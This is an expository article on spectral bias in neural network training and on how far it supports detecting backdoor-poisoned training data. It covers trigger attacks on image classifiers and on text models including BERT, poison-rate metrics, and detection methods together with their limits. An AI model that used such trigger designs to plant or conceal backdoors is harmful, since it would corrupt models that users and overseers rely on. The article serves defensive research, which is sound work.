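# Spectral bias in neural network training and the detection of backdoor poisoning

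## Backdoor poisoning and the meanings of frequency

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters. In each step of training by gradient descent, a program compares the network's outputs with the correct ones on some training examples and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. Networks trained this way tend to fit the slowly varying parts of the target function before the rapidly varying parts. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2019) called this tendency spectral bias in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, and Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) called it the frequency principle in *Frequency Principle*.

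In backdoor poisoning, an attacker plants training examples that pair a chosen pattern, the trigger, with an output the attacker wants. The trained model behaves normally on ordinary inputs but gives the attacker's output when the trigger appears. Some researchers connect this attack to spectral bias. They argue that the rule a trigger teaches varies slowly, that networks therefore learn it early, and that a defender can use this difference to find the planted examples. The argument depends heavily on what "frequency" means at each step, and the literature uses the word and related terms for at least four different things.

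### How a backdoor gets into a model

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) provides the standard image example. The researchers used 8,612 photographs of American stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs, with each type as a class. They copied some of the stop-sign images, added a yellow square the size of a Post-it note to each copy, labelled the copies as speed-limit signs and put them in the training data. The resulting network classified 90.3% of stop signs bearing the square as speed-limit signs. On unaltered signs it averaged 89.3% accuracy, against 90.0% for a network trained on clean data. The researchers then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

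Text works the same way. *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems* (Dai and Chen, 2019) describes an attack on a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, using a fixed sentence as the trigger. With 1% of the training reviews poisoned, the attack succeeded about 95% of the time. *Mitigating backdoor attacks in LSTM-based Text Classification Systems by Backdoor Keyword Identification* (2020), by the same researchers, shows a sample review that praises a film's acting, photography and story, with the words "I watched this 3D movie" added at the end. The backdoored model classifies this review as negative.

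Gu and colleagues let their attacker run the training as well as supply the data, but the defences related to spectral bias assume a weaker attacker. *Acquiring Clean Language Models from Backdoor Poisoned Datasets by Downscaling Frequency Space* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the attacker poisons a dataset, releases it on an open platform and has no further involvement. The defender downloads the data and controls everything afterwards. She can record the error on each sample, inspect gradients, discard samples and train again, but she does not know the trigger, the target output or which samples are poisoned.

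Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, survey attacks that cannot be found by searching the training data, because they edit the parameters of a published model or flip bits in the memory of the machine that runs it. They also distinguish dirty-label attacks, in which the poisoned sample has a false label, as in the examples above, from clean-label attacks, in which only the image is changed and the label still fits it.

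### Measuring the attack and the defence

The poison rate is the share of training samples that are poisoned, but papers differ on the denominator. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) used CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes, and added 500 poisoned images to one target class. They call this 10% because they divide by the original size of the target class, but the poisoned images make up about 1% of the whole training set.

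Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model answers correctly, and attack success rate is the share of test inputs carrying the trigger that produce the attacker's target output. An attacker wants both to be high. Tran and colleagues ran one attack with "bird" as the target label and 500 poisoned images. Clean accuracy was 92.32%, compared with 92.67% for a network trained on clean data, and attack success was 89.8%. Wu and colleagues trained the language model BERT on film-review sentences at a poison rate of 10%. When the trigger was a sentence, clean accuracy was 90.99% and attack success was 99.89%. When the trigger was a particular writing style, which is less conspicuous, clean accuracy was 91.71% and attack success was 77.19%.

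A defence can succeed without reducing the attack success rate to zero. In one CIFAR-10 attack with the target "cat", a network trained without poisoned images misclassified 8% of the triggered test images as cats through ordinary error, so 8% is the sensible baseline for judging a defence against that attack.

Defences that search for poisoned samples are measured by recall, precision and false positive rate. Recall is the share of poisoned samples that the defence flags, precision is the share of flagged samples that are poisoned, and the false positive rate is the share of clean samples that are flagged. Precision falls as poisoned samples get rarer, even if recall and the false positive rate stay the same, because the defence flags fewer poisoned samples but the same number of clean ones.

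The model learns a clean mapping, from ordinary inputs to their correct outputs, and a backdoor mapping, from inputs carrying the trigger to the attacker's target output. Both are parts of the single function that the network computes with one set of parameters. Wu and colleagues distinguish them by running the clean and the poisoned samples through the network and analysing the two sets of outputs separately.

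### Fourier analysis, from one input to many

Fourier analysis rewrites a function as a sum of waves. Take

f(x) = 2 sin(2πx) + 0.5 sin(16πx)

for x between 0 and 1. The first term is a slow wave, which completes one cycle over the interval. The second completes eight. At four points near the left end the values are:

| x | Slow wave | Fast wave | f(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/32 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
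| 3/32 | 1.11 | −0.50 | 0.61 |
| 5/32 | 1.66 | 0.50 | 2.16 |
| 7/32 | 1.96 | −0.50 | 1.46 |

Someone who has only the last column, for enough values of x, can recover the two waves. They multiply f by a test wave sin(2πkx), average the product over the interval, and double the result. This gives 2 for k = 1, 0.5 for k = 8, and zero for any other positive whole number, because the products of mismatched waves average to zero. The Fourier transform does this for every k at once, using cosines as well as sines so that it also detects waves that start at a different point. Spectral bias predicts that a network fitting f will approach the slow wave first. When it has matched that wave, the remaining error is the fast wave, which is never larger than 0.5.

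A classifier has many inputs. Xu and colleagues take the case of a network that looks at a handwritten digit of 28 by 28 pixels and outputs 0 or 1. It is a function of 784 numbers, so a frequency k becomes a list of 784 numbers too, one per pixel. For a dataset of n images x₁ … xₙ with outputs y₁ … yₙ, the transform is

ŷ(k) = (1/n) Σⱼ yⱼ exp(−2πi k·xⱼ),

where k·xⱼ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. Each entry of k tracks how fast the output changes with the brightness of one pixel. If the function has strong components at large k, a small change to the image can swing the answer.

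Nobody computes this in full, because the number of possible lists k grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Xu and colleagues use a filter instead. For each sample, they average the outputs of all samples, weighting sample j by exp(−|xᵢ − xⱼ|²/2δ) so that near neighbours count most. The average is the low-frequency part of the output at that sample, and the remainder is the high-frequency part. A sample whose neighbours all share its label is almost entirely low-frequency. When two close neighbours have opposite labels, much of the signal cancels in the average and is left in the high-frequency part. The width δ sets the boundary between low and high frequencies, so researchers have to try several values. Wu and colleagues apply the same filter to text, using a language model's word vectors in place of pixels.

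The discrete cosine transform (DCT) is a simpler related transform that rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of cosine waves, ordered from slow to fast. For a list a₀ … aₙ₋₁, the weight of wave k is Σⱼ aⱼ cos(πk(2j+1)/2n). The list (1, 1, 1, 1) has the weights (4, 0, 0, 0), so only the constant term is nonzero. The list (1, −1, 1, −1) has the weights (0, 1.08, 0, 2.61), mostly in the fastest wave. Reordering the same four numbers as (1, 1, −1, −1) changes the weights to (0, 2.61, 0, −1.08), mostly in a slow wave. Because the weights depend on the order of the entries, they are meaningful only if that order is meaningful.

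### Four uses of one word

| Use | What rises and falls | Along what |
|---|---|---|
| Mapping frequency | The network's output | Changes to the input |
| Image frequency | Pixel values | Position within one image |
| Frequency of a gradient array | The entries of one sample's gradient | The numbering of the parameters |
| Spectral signature | No wave is involved | The "spectrum" is the set of singular values of a matrix |

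Spectral bias concerns mapping frequency, whereas image frequency is a property of a single picture, independent of any network. *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* (Zeng, Park and colleagues, 2021) applies a two-dimensional DCT to images, which breaks each one into waves running across and down. Colours in photographs mostly change gradually and sharp edges are scarce, so low frequencies dominate; the average spectrum of natural images falls off roughly as one over the square of the frequency. Pasting a small white square onto a photograph adds high-frequency content because the square has hard edges. Zeng and colleagues found such traces in all the existing triggers they examined, though they also built smooth triggers without them.

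A smooth image can need a high-frequency mapping. Suppose every image is a uniform grey at one of 256 brightness levels, and the task is to say whether the level is even or odd. Each image has the lowest possible image frequency because its pixels are all the same, but the correct answer flips with every step in brightness, so the mapping has about the highest frequency possible on those images. Conversely, a fine checkerboard trigger in the corner of a photograph has the highest image frequency the pixel grid allows, but a low-frequency mapping can detect it. A network can add up the pixels where the white squares should be and subtract those where the black squares should be, which gives a score that rises linearly with the pattern's contrast. The high frequencies that Zeng and colleagues find in triggers are therefore consistent with the low frequencies that Wu and colleagues find in backdoor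 mappings.

The confusion is common enough that *Towards Combating Frequency Simplicity-biased Learning for Domain Generalization* (2024) warns about it. According to that paper, networks learn low frequencies first in the mapping sense, but which image frequencies they learn first depends on the dataset. In practice, they may often learn low image frequencies first too, because these account for most of the statistical structure of real photographs, and this helps keep the two meanings confused.

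Frequency in a gradient array is even further removed from mapping frequency. In *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining*, Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) compute each training sample's gradient for the last layer of a language model, which turns internal features into scores for words. The gradient is a table with a row for each vocabulary item and a column for each internal feature. They apply a two-dimensional DCT to it and keep the lowest-frequency 1/64 of the coefficients. They build on the earlier finding about mapping frequency, reasoning that if the model learns the backdoor faster, poisoned samples should cause different parameter updates. That is a reasonable hunch, but the DCT measures how the gradient varies across row and column numbers, and internal features have no natural order. Renumbering them consistently would change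 the DCT, as reordering the four numbers did above, without changing the model's behaviour, so a "low-frequency" gradient in this sense is not evidence of a low-frequency mapping.

The term "spectral signatures" comes from Tran and colleagues, who use "spectral" in its linear-algebra sense, which is unrelated to Fourier frequency. In their method, the defender first trains a network on the suspect data. For each label, she collects the network's representations of all samples with that label, each a list of numbers from one of the later layers, and subtracts their average. A singular value decomposition then finds the direction in which these lists vary most. A sample's outlier score is the square of its component along that direction. The defender removes the samples with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as she thinks an attacker could have planted, and retrains the network from scratch.

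The method assumes that a poisoned class contains two populations. Because the trigger strongly predicts the label, the network amplifies it internally, and the samples that carry it become separated from the rest. Tran and colleagues prove that the top direction separates the two groups when the squared distance between their means is at least 6σ²/ε, where ε is the poisoned fraction of the class and σ² is an upper bound on the variance of either group in any direction. This requires a distance of about 7.7σ at ε = 0.1 and about 24.5σ at ε = 0.01. Although the condition is not necessary for separation, it shows why rare poison is harder to find with this method.

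In their experiments, adding poisoned plane images to the class "bird" raised the largest singular value from 1,194 to 1,613 and the second only from 1,116 to 1,207. In the attack on "bird" described earlier, one round of removal left 7 of the 500 poisoned images, and retraining cut attack success from 89.8% to 1.5%, close to the 1.2% of a network trained on clean data. The method also discards clean images. With a bound of 500 poisoned images, it removes 750 images per label, at least 250 of which must be clean. The same procedure failed on raw pixels. Renumbering the internal features would not change the method's scores, so no wave is involved. Later work uses "spectral" in the same sense, including *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), on models of program code, and *SCRUB-FL* (2026).

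### The argument from spectral bias to detection

The case for finding poisoned samples through spectral bias is a chain of four claims:

1. Networks fit the low-frequency parts of a target function first.
2. The backdoor mapping is lower in frequency than the clean mapping.
3. Networks therefore learn the backdoor mapping early.
4. A defender can therefore tell poisoned samples from clean ones.

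Wu and colleagues propose the first three. They take the first from the work on spectral bias and support the other two with measurements on BERT. The paper on gradient filtering adds the last.

The inference that a network learns the backdoor rule early is valid only if "frequency" means mapping frequency in both claims that use the word. Even then, mapping frequency is only one influence on how fast the network learns the rule. A rule taught by one training sample in a thousand affects the parameters far less often than a rule taught by one in ten, and a low mapping frequency may not make up for that. Early learning of the rule is also not enough to identify the poisoned samples, since many clean samples are easy and the network fits those early too.

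An intermediate step in the argument can also be wrong even if the conclusion is right. Poisoned samples might stand out because they all share one feature and one label, whatever the frequency of the mapping. The spectral signatures method relies on something like this and does not use frequency. A detector's success at finding poisoned samples is therefore weak evidence for the theory that inspired it.

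## Experiments showing that networks fit low frequencies first

The claim that networks fit low frequencies first has the most evidence of any in the chain. According to the review *Spectral methods* (2026), two research groups observed this at about the same time. Both started with functions of a single input, for which a computer can calculate the full Fourier transform, and then had to find substitutes for the transform on images.

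### Sums of sine waves

Rahaman and colleagues built a target function from ten sine waves, completing 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 50 cycles between 0 and 1. Each wave had a random starting point. They sampled the function at 200 evenly spaced points and trained a network on the samples for 80,000 steps. The network had six layers of 256 units and used the ReLU activation function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Every 100 steps, the researchers took the Fourier transform of the network's output and compared the size of each wave with its size in the target. They averaged the results over ten runs.

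In the first version, all ten waves had the same amplitude, and the network matched them in order from slowest to fastest. In the second version, the amplitude rose from 0.1 for the slowest wave to 1 for the fastest. Squared error grows with the square of the amplitude, so the fastest wave contributed 100 times as much to the initial error as the slowest. The network still matched the slow waves first, whereas a procedure that removed the largest error first would have started with the fastest wave.

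The second version matters because in most real data the low-frequency components are also the largest. *Binned Spectral Power Loss for Improved Prediction of Chaotic Systems* (2025) attributes the fitting order partly to size, because the largest components, which tend to be low-frequency, dominate the mean squared error early in training. Rahaman and colleagues' result shows that size cannot be the whole explanation, although it probably adds to the effect on real data.

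Rahaman and colleagues also tested how easily changes to a network's parameters disrupt the waves it has fitted. After training a network on nine waves of equal amplitude, they moved its parameters a set distance in a random direction and measured the waves again, averaging the results over 100 directions. The high-frequency waves were disrupted much more than the low-frequency ones. They infer that a network can only express high frequencies when many parameters are finely tuned to each other. This experiment tested trained networks, so it is indirect evidence about the order of learning.

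Xu and colleagues used a simpler target, sin(x) + sin(3x) + sin(5x), and a network with one hidden layer of 8,000 units. Their activation function was tanh, a smooth S-shaped curve. They tracked the relative error at each frequency k,

Δ(k) = |ĥ(k) − f̂(k)| / |f̂(k)|,

where f̂ is the Fourier transform of the target and ĥ that of the network's output. The error at frequency 1 fell quickly, the error at 3 much more slowly, and the error at 5 more slowly still. The order therefore does not require a deep network or the sharp corner in ReLU.

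### Measuring frequency in images

Rahaman and colleagues avoided the high-dimensional Fourier transform by adding a wave of known frequency to the labels. They took images of two digits from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, labelled one digit 0 and the other 1, and added β sin(k‖x‖) to each label. Here ‖x‖ is the length of the vector of pixel values, β sets the strength of the noise and k sets its frequency. They trained on the noisy labels and measured the error on other images against clean labels.

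Low-frequency noise did lasting damage because the network fitted it along with the digits. With high-frequency noise, the error against the clean labels fell early in training, then rose again as the network fitted the noise. Stronger high-frequency noise hardly changed the lowest error the network reached. A related experiment replaced ordinary waves with functions derived from the distances between the images, which resemble waves of increasing frequency. At around the 200th training step, the network matched the clean labels but had not yet fitted the high-frequency noise.

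Xu and colleagues objected that this method contaminates the labels, and that Rahaman and colleagues had tested it only on a fully connected network with squared error. They used two methods that leave the training data unchanged.

In the first method, projection, the researcher picks a direction p in the space of images, reduces each image xⱼ to the number p·xⱼ, and takes a one-dimensional Fourier transform over that number.

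Xu and colleagues mostly measured frequency along the first principal component, the direction in which the images vary most. They trained a fully connected network on MNIST and a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, and in both, the low frequencies converged first. Other directions gave similar results. But nobody can check every direction in a space of 784 or 3,072 dimensions, and a function can be smooth along one direction and rough along another.

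The second method, filtering, covers all directions at once. It is the weighted average over neighbouring samples described earlier, and in full it reads

yᵢ(low) = Σⱼ yⱼ G(xᵢ − xⱼ) / Σⱼ G(xᵢ − xⱼ), with G(xᵢ − xⱼ) = exp(−|xᵢ − xⱼ|²/2δ),

yᵢ(high) = yᵢ − yᵢ(low).

Averaging a function over nearby images with Gaussian weights multiplies its Fourier transform by another Gaussian, which is close to 1 at low frequencies and close to 0 at high ones. If the weights have variance δ, the second Gaussian has variance 1/δ, so a wider average keeps only the lowest frequencies.

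A small example shows how much depends on δ. It has four samples with one-dimensional inputs 0, 1, 10 and 11. The first three are labelled 1 and the last is labelled 0.

| Position | Label | Low part, δ = 1 | High part, δ = 1 | Low part, δ = 100 | High part, δ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
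| 11 | 0 | 0.38 | −0.38 | 0.68 | −0.68 |

Only the two neighbours that disagree have a high-frequency part with the narrow average, but every sample has one with the wide average because the odd label at 11 affects the whole set.

Xu and colleagues split the network's outputs h in the same way and computed a relative error for each part:

e(low) = √( Σᵢ |yᵢ(low) − hᵢ(low)|² / Σᵢ |yᵢ(low)|² ),

with e(high) defined likewise. They committed themselves to a clear test. If e(low) stays below e(high) during training for a range of values of δ, the frequency principle holds for that network, and otherwise it is false. They ran the test on a fully connected network with MNIST, and on two convolutional networks with CIFAR-10, a small one and the much larger VGG16. In all three, e(low) fell much faster. The CIFAR-10 networks used cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, so the effect is not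 peculiar to squared error.

This measure favours the principle because the low-frequency part includes the constant term. With ten equally common classes, a network that gives every class a score of 0.1 on every image has learned nothing useful, but if the average is very wide, the network already matches the low-frequency part almost perfectly. This is a good reason to trust results from narrower averages more.

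The measured spectrum also depends on which samples the researcher has. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the parity function, which multiplies ten numbers that are each 1 or −1. Changing any one number flips the sign of the product, so the function's power lies at high frequencies. On 200 randomly chosen inputs of the 1,024 possible, the Fourier transform showed low frequencies that the full function does not have. A network trained on those 200 inputs learned a function that differed from parity at almost all frequencies. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the network fitting the spurious low frequencies first. The same problem could affect measurements of a backdoor mapping's frequency from a small number of poisoned samples.

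### Larger image classifiers

Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, tested six networks on CIFAR-10 and ten on ImageNet, a dataset of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. For CIFAR-10 they extended the method of adding waves to labels. They took a fraction S of each label's weight from the correct class and spread it evenly over all ten classes. If S is 0.2, the correct class gets 0.82 and each of the others gets 0.02. They varied S as a wave over the image's norm, ‖x‖, and trained the network on these labels. They then measured its error on held-out images against both the clean and the altered labels. A gap between the two errors shows that the network has started to fit the wave.

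The networks fitted sufficiently low-frequency waves almost immediately but never fitted sufficiently high-frequency ones in 250 epochs (passes through the training data). This is probably the most direct evidence of spectral bias in a high-accuracy image classifier.

Fridovich-Keil and colleagues then pointed the waves in particular directions, each corresponding to one image frequency. A network fitted a wave most readily when the wave ran along a low, though not zero, image frequency. The experiment therefore measured a link between image frequency and mapping frequency. They do not claim to know the cause. One possibility is that photographs vary more in those directions, which gives the network denser samples there. The convolutional design could also be responsible.

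Their other method needs no special training. They blended one held-out image into another in 50 to 100 small steps, recorded the network's output at each step, and computed what share of the output's variation was high-frequency. On CIFAR-10, this share rose during training for paths between images of different classes and fell for paths between images of the same class. So as training goes on, the learned function becomes sharper at the boundaries between classes and flatter inside them.

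On ImageNet the share also rose between classes. Within classes it fell for some networks, such as ResNets, and rose for others, such as CoAtNets, which combine convolution with the attention used in transformers. The ImageNet evidence is weaker than the CIFAR-10 evidence because Fridovich-Keil and colleagues used only the blending method on ImageNet. That method describes the shape of the learned function at different stages of training, but not which part of a known target the network fits first. A half-and-half blend of two photographs is also unlike anything in the training data.

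### Deeper and shallower networks

Xu and Zhou (2020), in *Deep frequency principle towards understanding why deeper learning is faster*, asked what the last layers of a network have to learn. They treated a hidden layer's outputs as the inputs to the layers after it, and called the mapping from these outputs to the correct labels the effective target function. To find its frequency, they applied the Gaussian filter again, using distances between hidden outputs instead of distances between images, and computed the low-frequency ratio Σ|y(low)|² / Σ|y|². Plotting how fast this ratio grows with 1/δ shows which frequencies hold most of the function's power.

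Xu and Zhou compared four versions of ResNet18, a convolutional network, on 40,000 CIFAR-10 images. Each version had one convolutional section fewer than the one before, and all four had the same final layers. The deeper versions reached a given training accuracy in fewer epochs. Before training, the function that the final layers had to learn, called their effective target, had a higher frequency in the deeper versions than in the shallower ones, but training lowered that frequency faster. They found the same pattern within a single fully connected network trained on MNIST. By the end of training, the deeper the hidden layer, the lower the frequency of its effective target. They named this the deep frequency principle.

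The principle did not hold in very deep plain networks. Among networks with 20, 60 and 80 fully connected layers, the deeper ones learned more slowly, and their last layers had to fit a higher-frequency target. With residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, depth had hardly any effect and the networks learned at almost the same speed.

Xu and Zhou suggest that depth speeds up learning because it gives the last layers a low-frequency function to fit. Their experiments do not settle whether the lower frequency causes the faster learning or results from it, since a network that is learning well groups images of the same class together in its hidden layers, and this by itself lowers the frequency of the effective target. The experiments do show that the frequency of a task depends on the space in which the researcher measures distances. The same labels can form a high-frequency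 function of the pixels and a low-frequency function of a hidden layer, and which of these a paper measures will matter when the function is a backdoor mapping.

### Transformers and language models

There is little evidence that transformers, the architecture of current large language models, fit low frequencies first. Wu and colleagues applied the Gaussian filter to BERT, a small transformer by current standards, while training it to classify poisoned text, but their results bear mainly on the second claim in the chain. *Natural Spectral Fusion* (2025) lists text among the kinds of data on which researchers have confirmed the low-to-high order, but only in a summary of earlier literature.

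*Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations* (2025) studies a setting closer to language models, a transformer that has already been trained. It proves, under assumptions about the transformer's attention patterns and input data, that its internal representations settle into a low-frequency form as the prompt gets longer. The parameters don't change while this happens, so the result doesn't show which functions a network learns first. The paper names analysing pre-training as a key next step.

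A direct test of spectral bias in a large language model would split the model's error into low- and high-frequency parts and track both through training. Published tests of this kind are hard to find, even among work from 2025 and 2026. One obstacle is that splitting the error by frequency requires a distance between inputs. Images have at least a crude one, but text consists of separate words, so researchers have to take distances from some model's word vectors, and the result may depend on which vectors they choose. Arguments about spectral bias in large language models mostly extrapolate from image classifiers and from models like BERT.

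### Differential equations and physics

This bias also matters to researchers who use neural networks to solve equations, because it limits the accuracy of their solutions. Xu and colleagues trained a network to solve Poisson's equation, which is common in physics and engineering, in a case where the exact solution contains both slow and fast waves. The network found the slow waves first, whereas the Jacobi method, a standard technique that repeatedly updates each point of a grid from its neighbours, reduced the error in the fast waves first. The researchers then trained the network for a while and handed its output to the Jacobi method. Switching too early meant the Jacobi method took a long time to reduce the error in the slow waves, and switching too late wasted training time on the fast ones.

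Later work still reports the problem. *On understanding and overcoming spectral biases of deep neural network learning methods* (2025), a review of neural network methods for differential equations, finds that they have significant difficulty with solutions that span a wide range of frequencies. *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026), a theoretical physics paper, reports that the high-frequency error often remains substantial after the total error has almost stopped falling. A flat training curve therefore doesn't show that the network has fit every frequency.

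### What weakens or reverses the bias

The activation function strongly affects spectral bias. In *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Hong, Siegel and colleagues (2022) compared tanh and ReLU with a function they call Hat, which rises in a straight line from 0 to 1, falls back to 0, and is 0 everywhere else. Networks with tanh and ReLU fitted low frequencies first, while networks with Hat showed no such order. On Rahaman and colleagues' sum of ten waves, the ReLU network still had an error of about 10⁻³ after 80,000 epochs, whereas the Hat networks reached about 10⁻²² after 800. The Hat network also fitted the high-frequency part of noisy MNIST labels much faster.

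Hong and colleagues used different starting weights and learning rates for the ReLU and Hat networks in the ten-wave experiment, so it does not completely isolate the effect of the activation function. However, they also give a mathematical argument that the activation function's shape matters, and the difference in error between the two networks is very large. *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* also distinguishes among the usual activation functions, noting that ReLU allows the network's output to have sharp corners, which weakens the bias.

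The size of the initial weights matters too. Xu and colleagues proved that in a network with one hidden layer of tanh units and small enough weights, the gradient from a lower frequency outweighs the gradient from a higher one for all but an exponentially small share of weight settings. The theorem does not cover large weights. Hong and colleagues cite an analysis by Greg Yang and Hadi Salman in which a network with an S-shaped activation function has no spectral bias if its initial weights are suitable.

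The form of the input can weaken the bias or even reverse it. Rahaman and colleagues trained networks to fit waves that complete 20 to 200 cycles as a number z goes from 0 to 1. Instead of z, the network received the coordinates of a matching point on a closed curve in the plane. When the curve was a circle, the network strongly favoured the slow waves. When they bent the curve into a flower shape, this bias weakened as they added petals, and the task became easier. A winding curve lets a network produce a fast wave along it using a function that varies more slowly across the plane.

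*Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (2026) gives a theoretical example in which the usual low-to-high order is fully reversed. It analyses very deep networks in a simplified setting where the first layer turns the input into a set of waves, an encoding that many practical systems also use. If those waves cluster around some frequency μ, the network learns frequencies near μ before lower ones. The usual preference for low frequencies is the special case μ = 0. The paper concludes that training favours whatever patterns dominate the inputs as the network receives them.

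Changing the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates, seems to matter less. *On understanding and overcoming spectral biases of deep neural network learning methods* reports that networks still fit low frequencies first under L-BFGS and other quasi-Newton methods, which also estimate the curvature of the error. Changing the loss can have more effect. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) lists several ways to tune the strength of the bias, including losses that also penalise errors in the function's derivatives. Such losses give high frequencies more weight because fast waves have steep slopes. Strong data augmentation (training on altered copies of the samples) can also disturb the order or mix the frequencies, according to *Natural Spectral Fusion*.

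The findings on width appear to conflict. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues found that wider convolutional networks fitted a wave of a given frequency more readily, which they describe as a weaker bias. Hong and colleagues found that widening a ReLU network with one hidden layer strengthened the bias. The two groups studied different networks and measured different things. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues measured how well a network fitted one frequency during a fixed amount of training, while Hong and colleagues compared how fast a network learned different frequencies. A wider network could learn every frequency faster and still have a larger gap in learning speed between low and high frequencies.

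### From frequencies to individual samples

These experiments all concern the frequency components of a function. But a defender looking for poisoned data has to rank individual samples, and each sample's label combines low and high frequencies.

Hacohen and Weinshall (2022), in *Principal Components Bias in Over-parameterized Linear Models*, tested whether spectral bias explains which images a network learns early. They trained collections of networks and scored each image by how often the networks classified it correctly during training, so images learned early scored high. As a stand-in for frequency, they counted how many of an image's nearest neighbours belonged to the same class, because an image surrounded by images of other classes should require a high-frequency function.

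On a dataset of five kinds of small mammal, Hacohen and Weinshall measured a correlation of 0.46 between the two scores when they found neighbours by comparing pixels, and 0.85 when they compared outputs of the network's second-to-last layer. On a 20-class subset of ImageNet, the pixel-based correlation disappeared. They conclude that spectral bias alone cannot adequately explain the learning order. The higher hidden-layer correlation is of limited help in explaining that order, because the network has to learn the hidden representation first.

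They found that the principal components of the images were a better predictor. For each photograph in a set of cats and dogs, they counted how many of the leading components a linear classifier needed to classify it correctly. This number had a correlation of −0.93 with the learning score of 100 convolutional networks, so images that needed fewer components were learned earlier. They then trained networks on CIFAR-10 images rescaled to vary equally in every direction, which removes any advantage of the leading components. Among the fastest-learned fifth of the images, the agreement between separately trained networks on the learning order fell by about half. It fell much less over the whole dataset, so the components matter most at the start of training.

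Mapping frequency depends on both the inputs and the labels, but principal components depend only on the inputs. A small backdoor trigger on a few images adds very little to the total variation in the pixels, so a bias toward the leading components gives no reason to expect a network to learn the trigger early. If networks do learn triggers early, the cause must be the relation between the trigger and its label, or the features that the network builds during training.

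## Why gradient descent fits low frequencies first

The most complete explanation of spectral bias comes from very wide networks, where training is simple enough to solve mathematically. The error splits into separate parts that each shrink at their own fixed rate, and in the cases researchers have worked out, the low-frequency parts mostly shrink fastest. One other argument starts from the shape of the activation function, and another from the pieces that make up a ReLU network.

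### How one training step changes the errors

Let f(x) be the network's output for input x, and let rⱼ = f(xⱼ) − yⱼ be its error on training sample j. Squared loss adds up ½rⱼ² over all samples. The gradient ∇f(xⱼ) lists how much the output at xⱼ changes when each parameter changes slightly. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes the parameters by

Δw = −η Σⱼ rⱼ ∇f(xⱼ).

If the step is small, the output at any sample xᵢ changes by ∇f(xᵢ)·Δw, which works out as

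Δf(xᵢ) = −η Σⱼ K(xᵢ, xⱼ) rⱼ, with K(xᵢ, xⱼ) = ∇f(xᵢ)·∇f(xⱼ).

K is the neural tangent kernel, which Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler introduced in 2018. It measures how much correcting the network's output on one sample changes its output on another.

In a sufficiently wide network, each parameter moves so little during training that K hardly changes. Researchers call this regime lazy training. Since the labels are fixed, any change in the output is also a change in the error, and every step multiplies the list of errors by the same matrix:

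r(t+1) = (I − ηK) r(t).

An eigenvector of K is a pattern of errors across the samples that K only rescales, and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue λ. (For a continuous range of inputs, the pattern is an eigenfunction.) Each step multiplies the error along this pattern by 1 − ηλ. After t steps the factor is (1 − ηλ)ᵗ, which is close to exp(−ηλt) when ηλ is small. The error therefore shrinks faster along patterns with larger eigenvalues.

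An example with two samples shows why the patterns learned fastest tend to be smooth. Suppose K is 1 between each sample and itself and 0.8 between the two, because they are close neighbours. One eigenvector is (1, 1), where both samples have the same error, and its eigenvalue is 1.8. The other is (1, −1), where the errors are opposite, and its eigenvalue is 0.2. With η = 0.1, gradient descent takes 24 steps to cut the shared error to 1% of its starting size and 228 steps to do the same for the opposite errors. The update for each sample also reduces the other's error when the two errors are the same, but the updates mostly cancel when the errors are opposite. A rapidly varying function gives many neighbours opposite labels, so most of its error shrinks slowly.

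### A worked example

Suppose the eigenvectors are waves, the eigenvalue λ of frequency k is proportional to 1/k², and the learning rate η is set so that ηλ = 0.1 for frequency 1. Cutting a wave's error to 1% of its initial value then takes ln(100) × k²/0.1, or about 46k², steps.

| Frequency | Eigenvalue relative to frequency 1 | Steps to cut the error to 1% | Error left after 46 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
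| 1 | 1 | 46 | 1% |
| 2 | 1/4 | 184 | 32% |
| 5 | 1/25 | 1,151 | 83% |
| 10 | 1/100 | 4,605 | 96% |

Frequency 10 takes 100 times as many steps to fit as frequency 1. Raising the learning rate helps only up to a limit set by the low frequencies, which have the largest eigenvalues. If ηλ exceeds 2 for the largest eigenvalue, the factor 1 − ηλ falls below −1 and that part of the error grows with each step.

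The formula for a wave's rate does not include its amplitude, so a wave with ten times the amplitude starts with ten times the error but loses the same percentage of it per step. This is consistent with the experiment by Rahaman and colleagues in which the network matched the low-frequency waves first, even though the highest-frequency waves had the largest amplitudes.

### Inputs spread evenly on a circle or sphere

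Basri, Jacobs and colleagues (2019), in *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies*, calculated the eigenvalues for a ReLU network with one hidden layer, training only the first layer's parameters. Their inputs were points spread evenly around a circle. For two points separated by an angle θ, the kernel is

K(θ) = (cos θ + 1)(π − |θ|) / 4π,

which is 0.5 for a point with itself, 0.125 for points a quarter-turn apart and 0 for opposite points. Because K depends only on the angle, its eigenvectors are sine and cosine waves around the circle, and its eigenvalues are the strengths of those waves in K itself. The broad hump of K consists mostly of slow waves. Its sharp peak at θ = 0 adds fast waves, whose strength falls off as 1/k².

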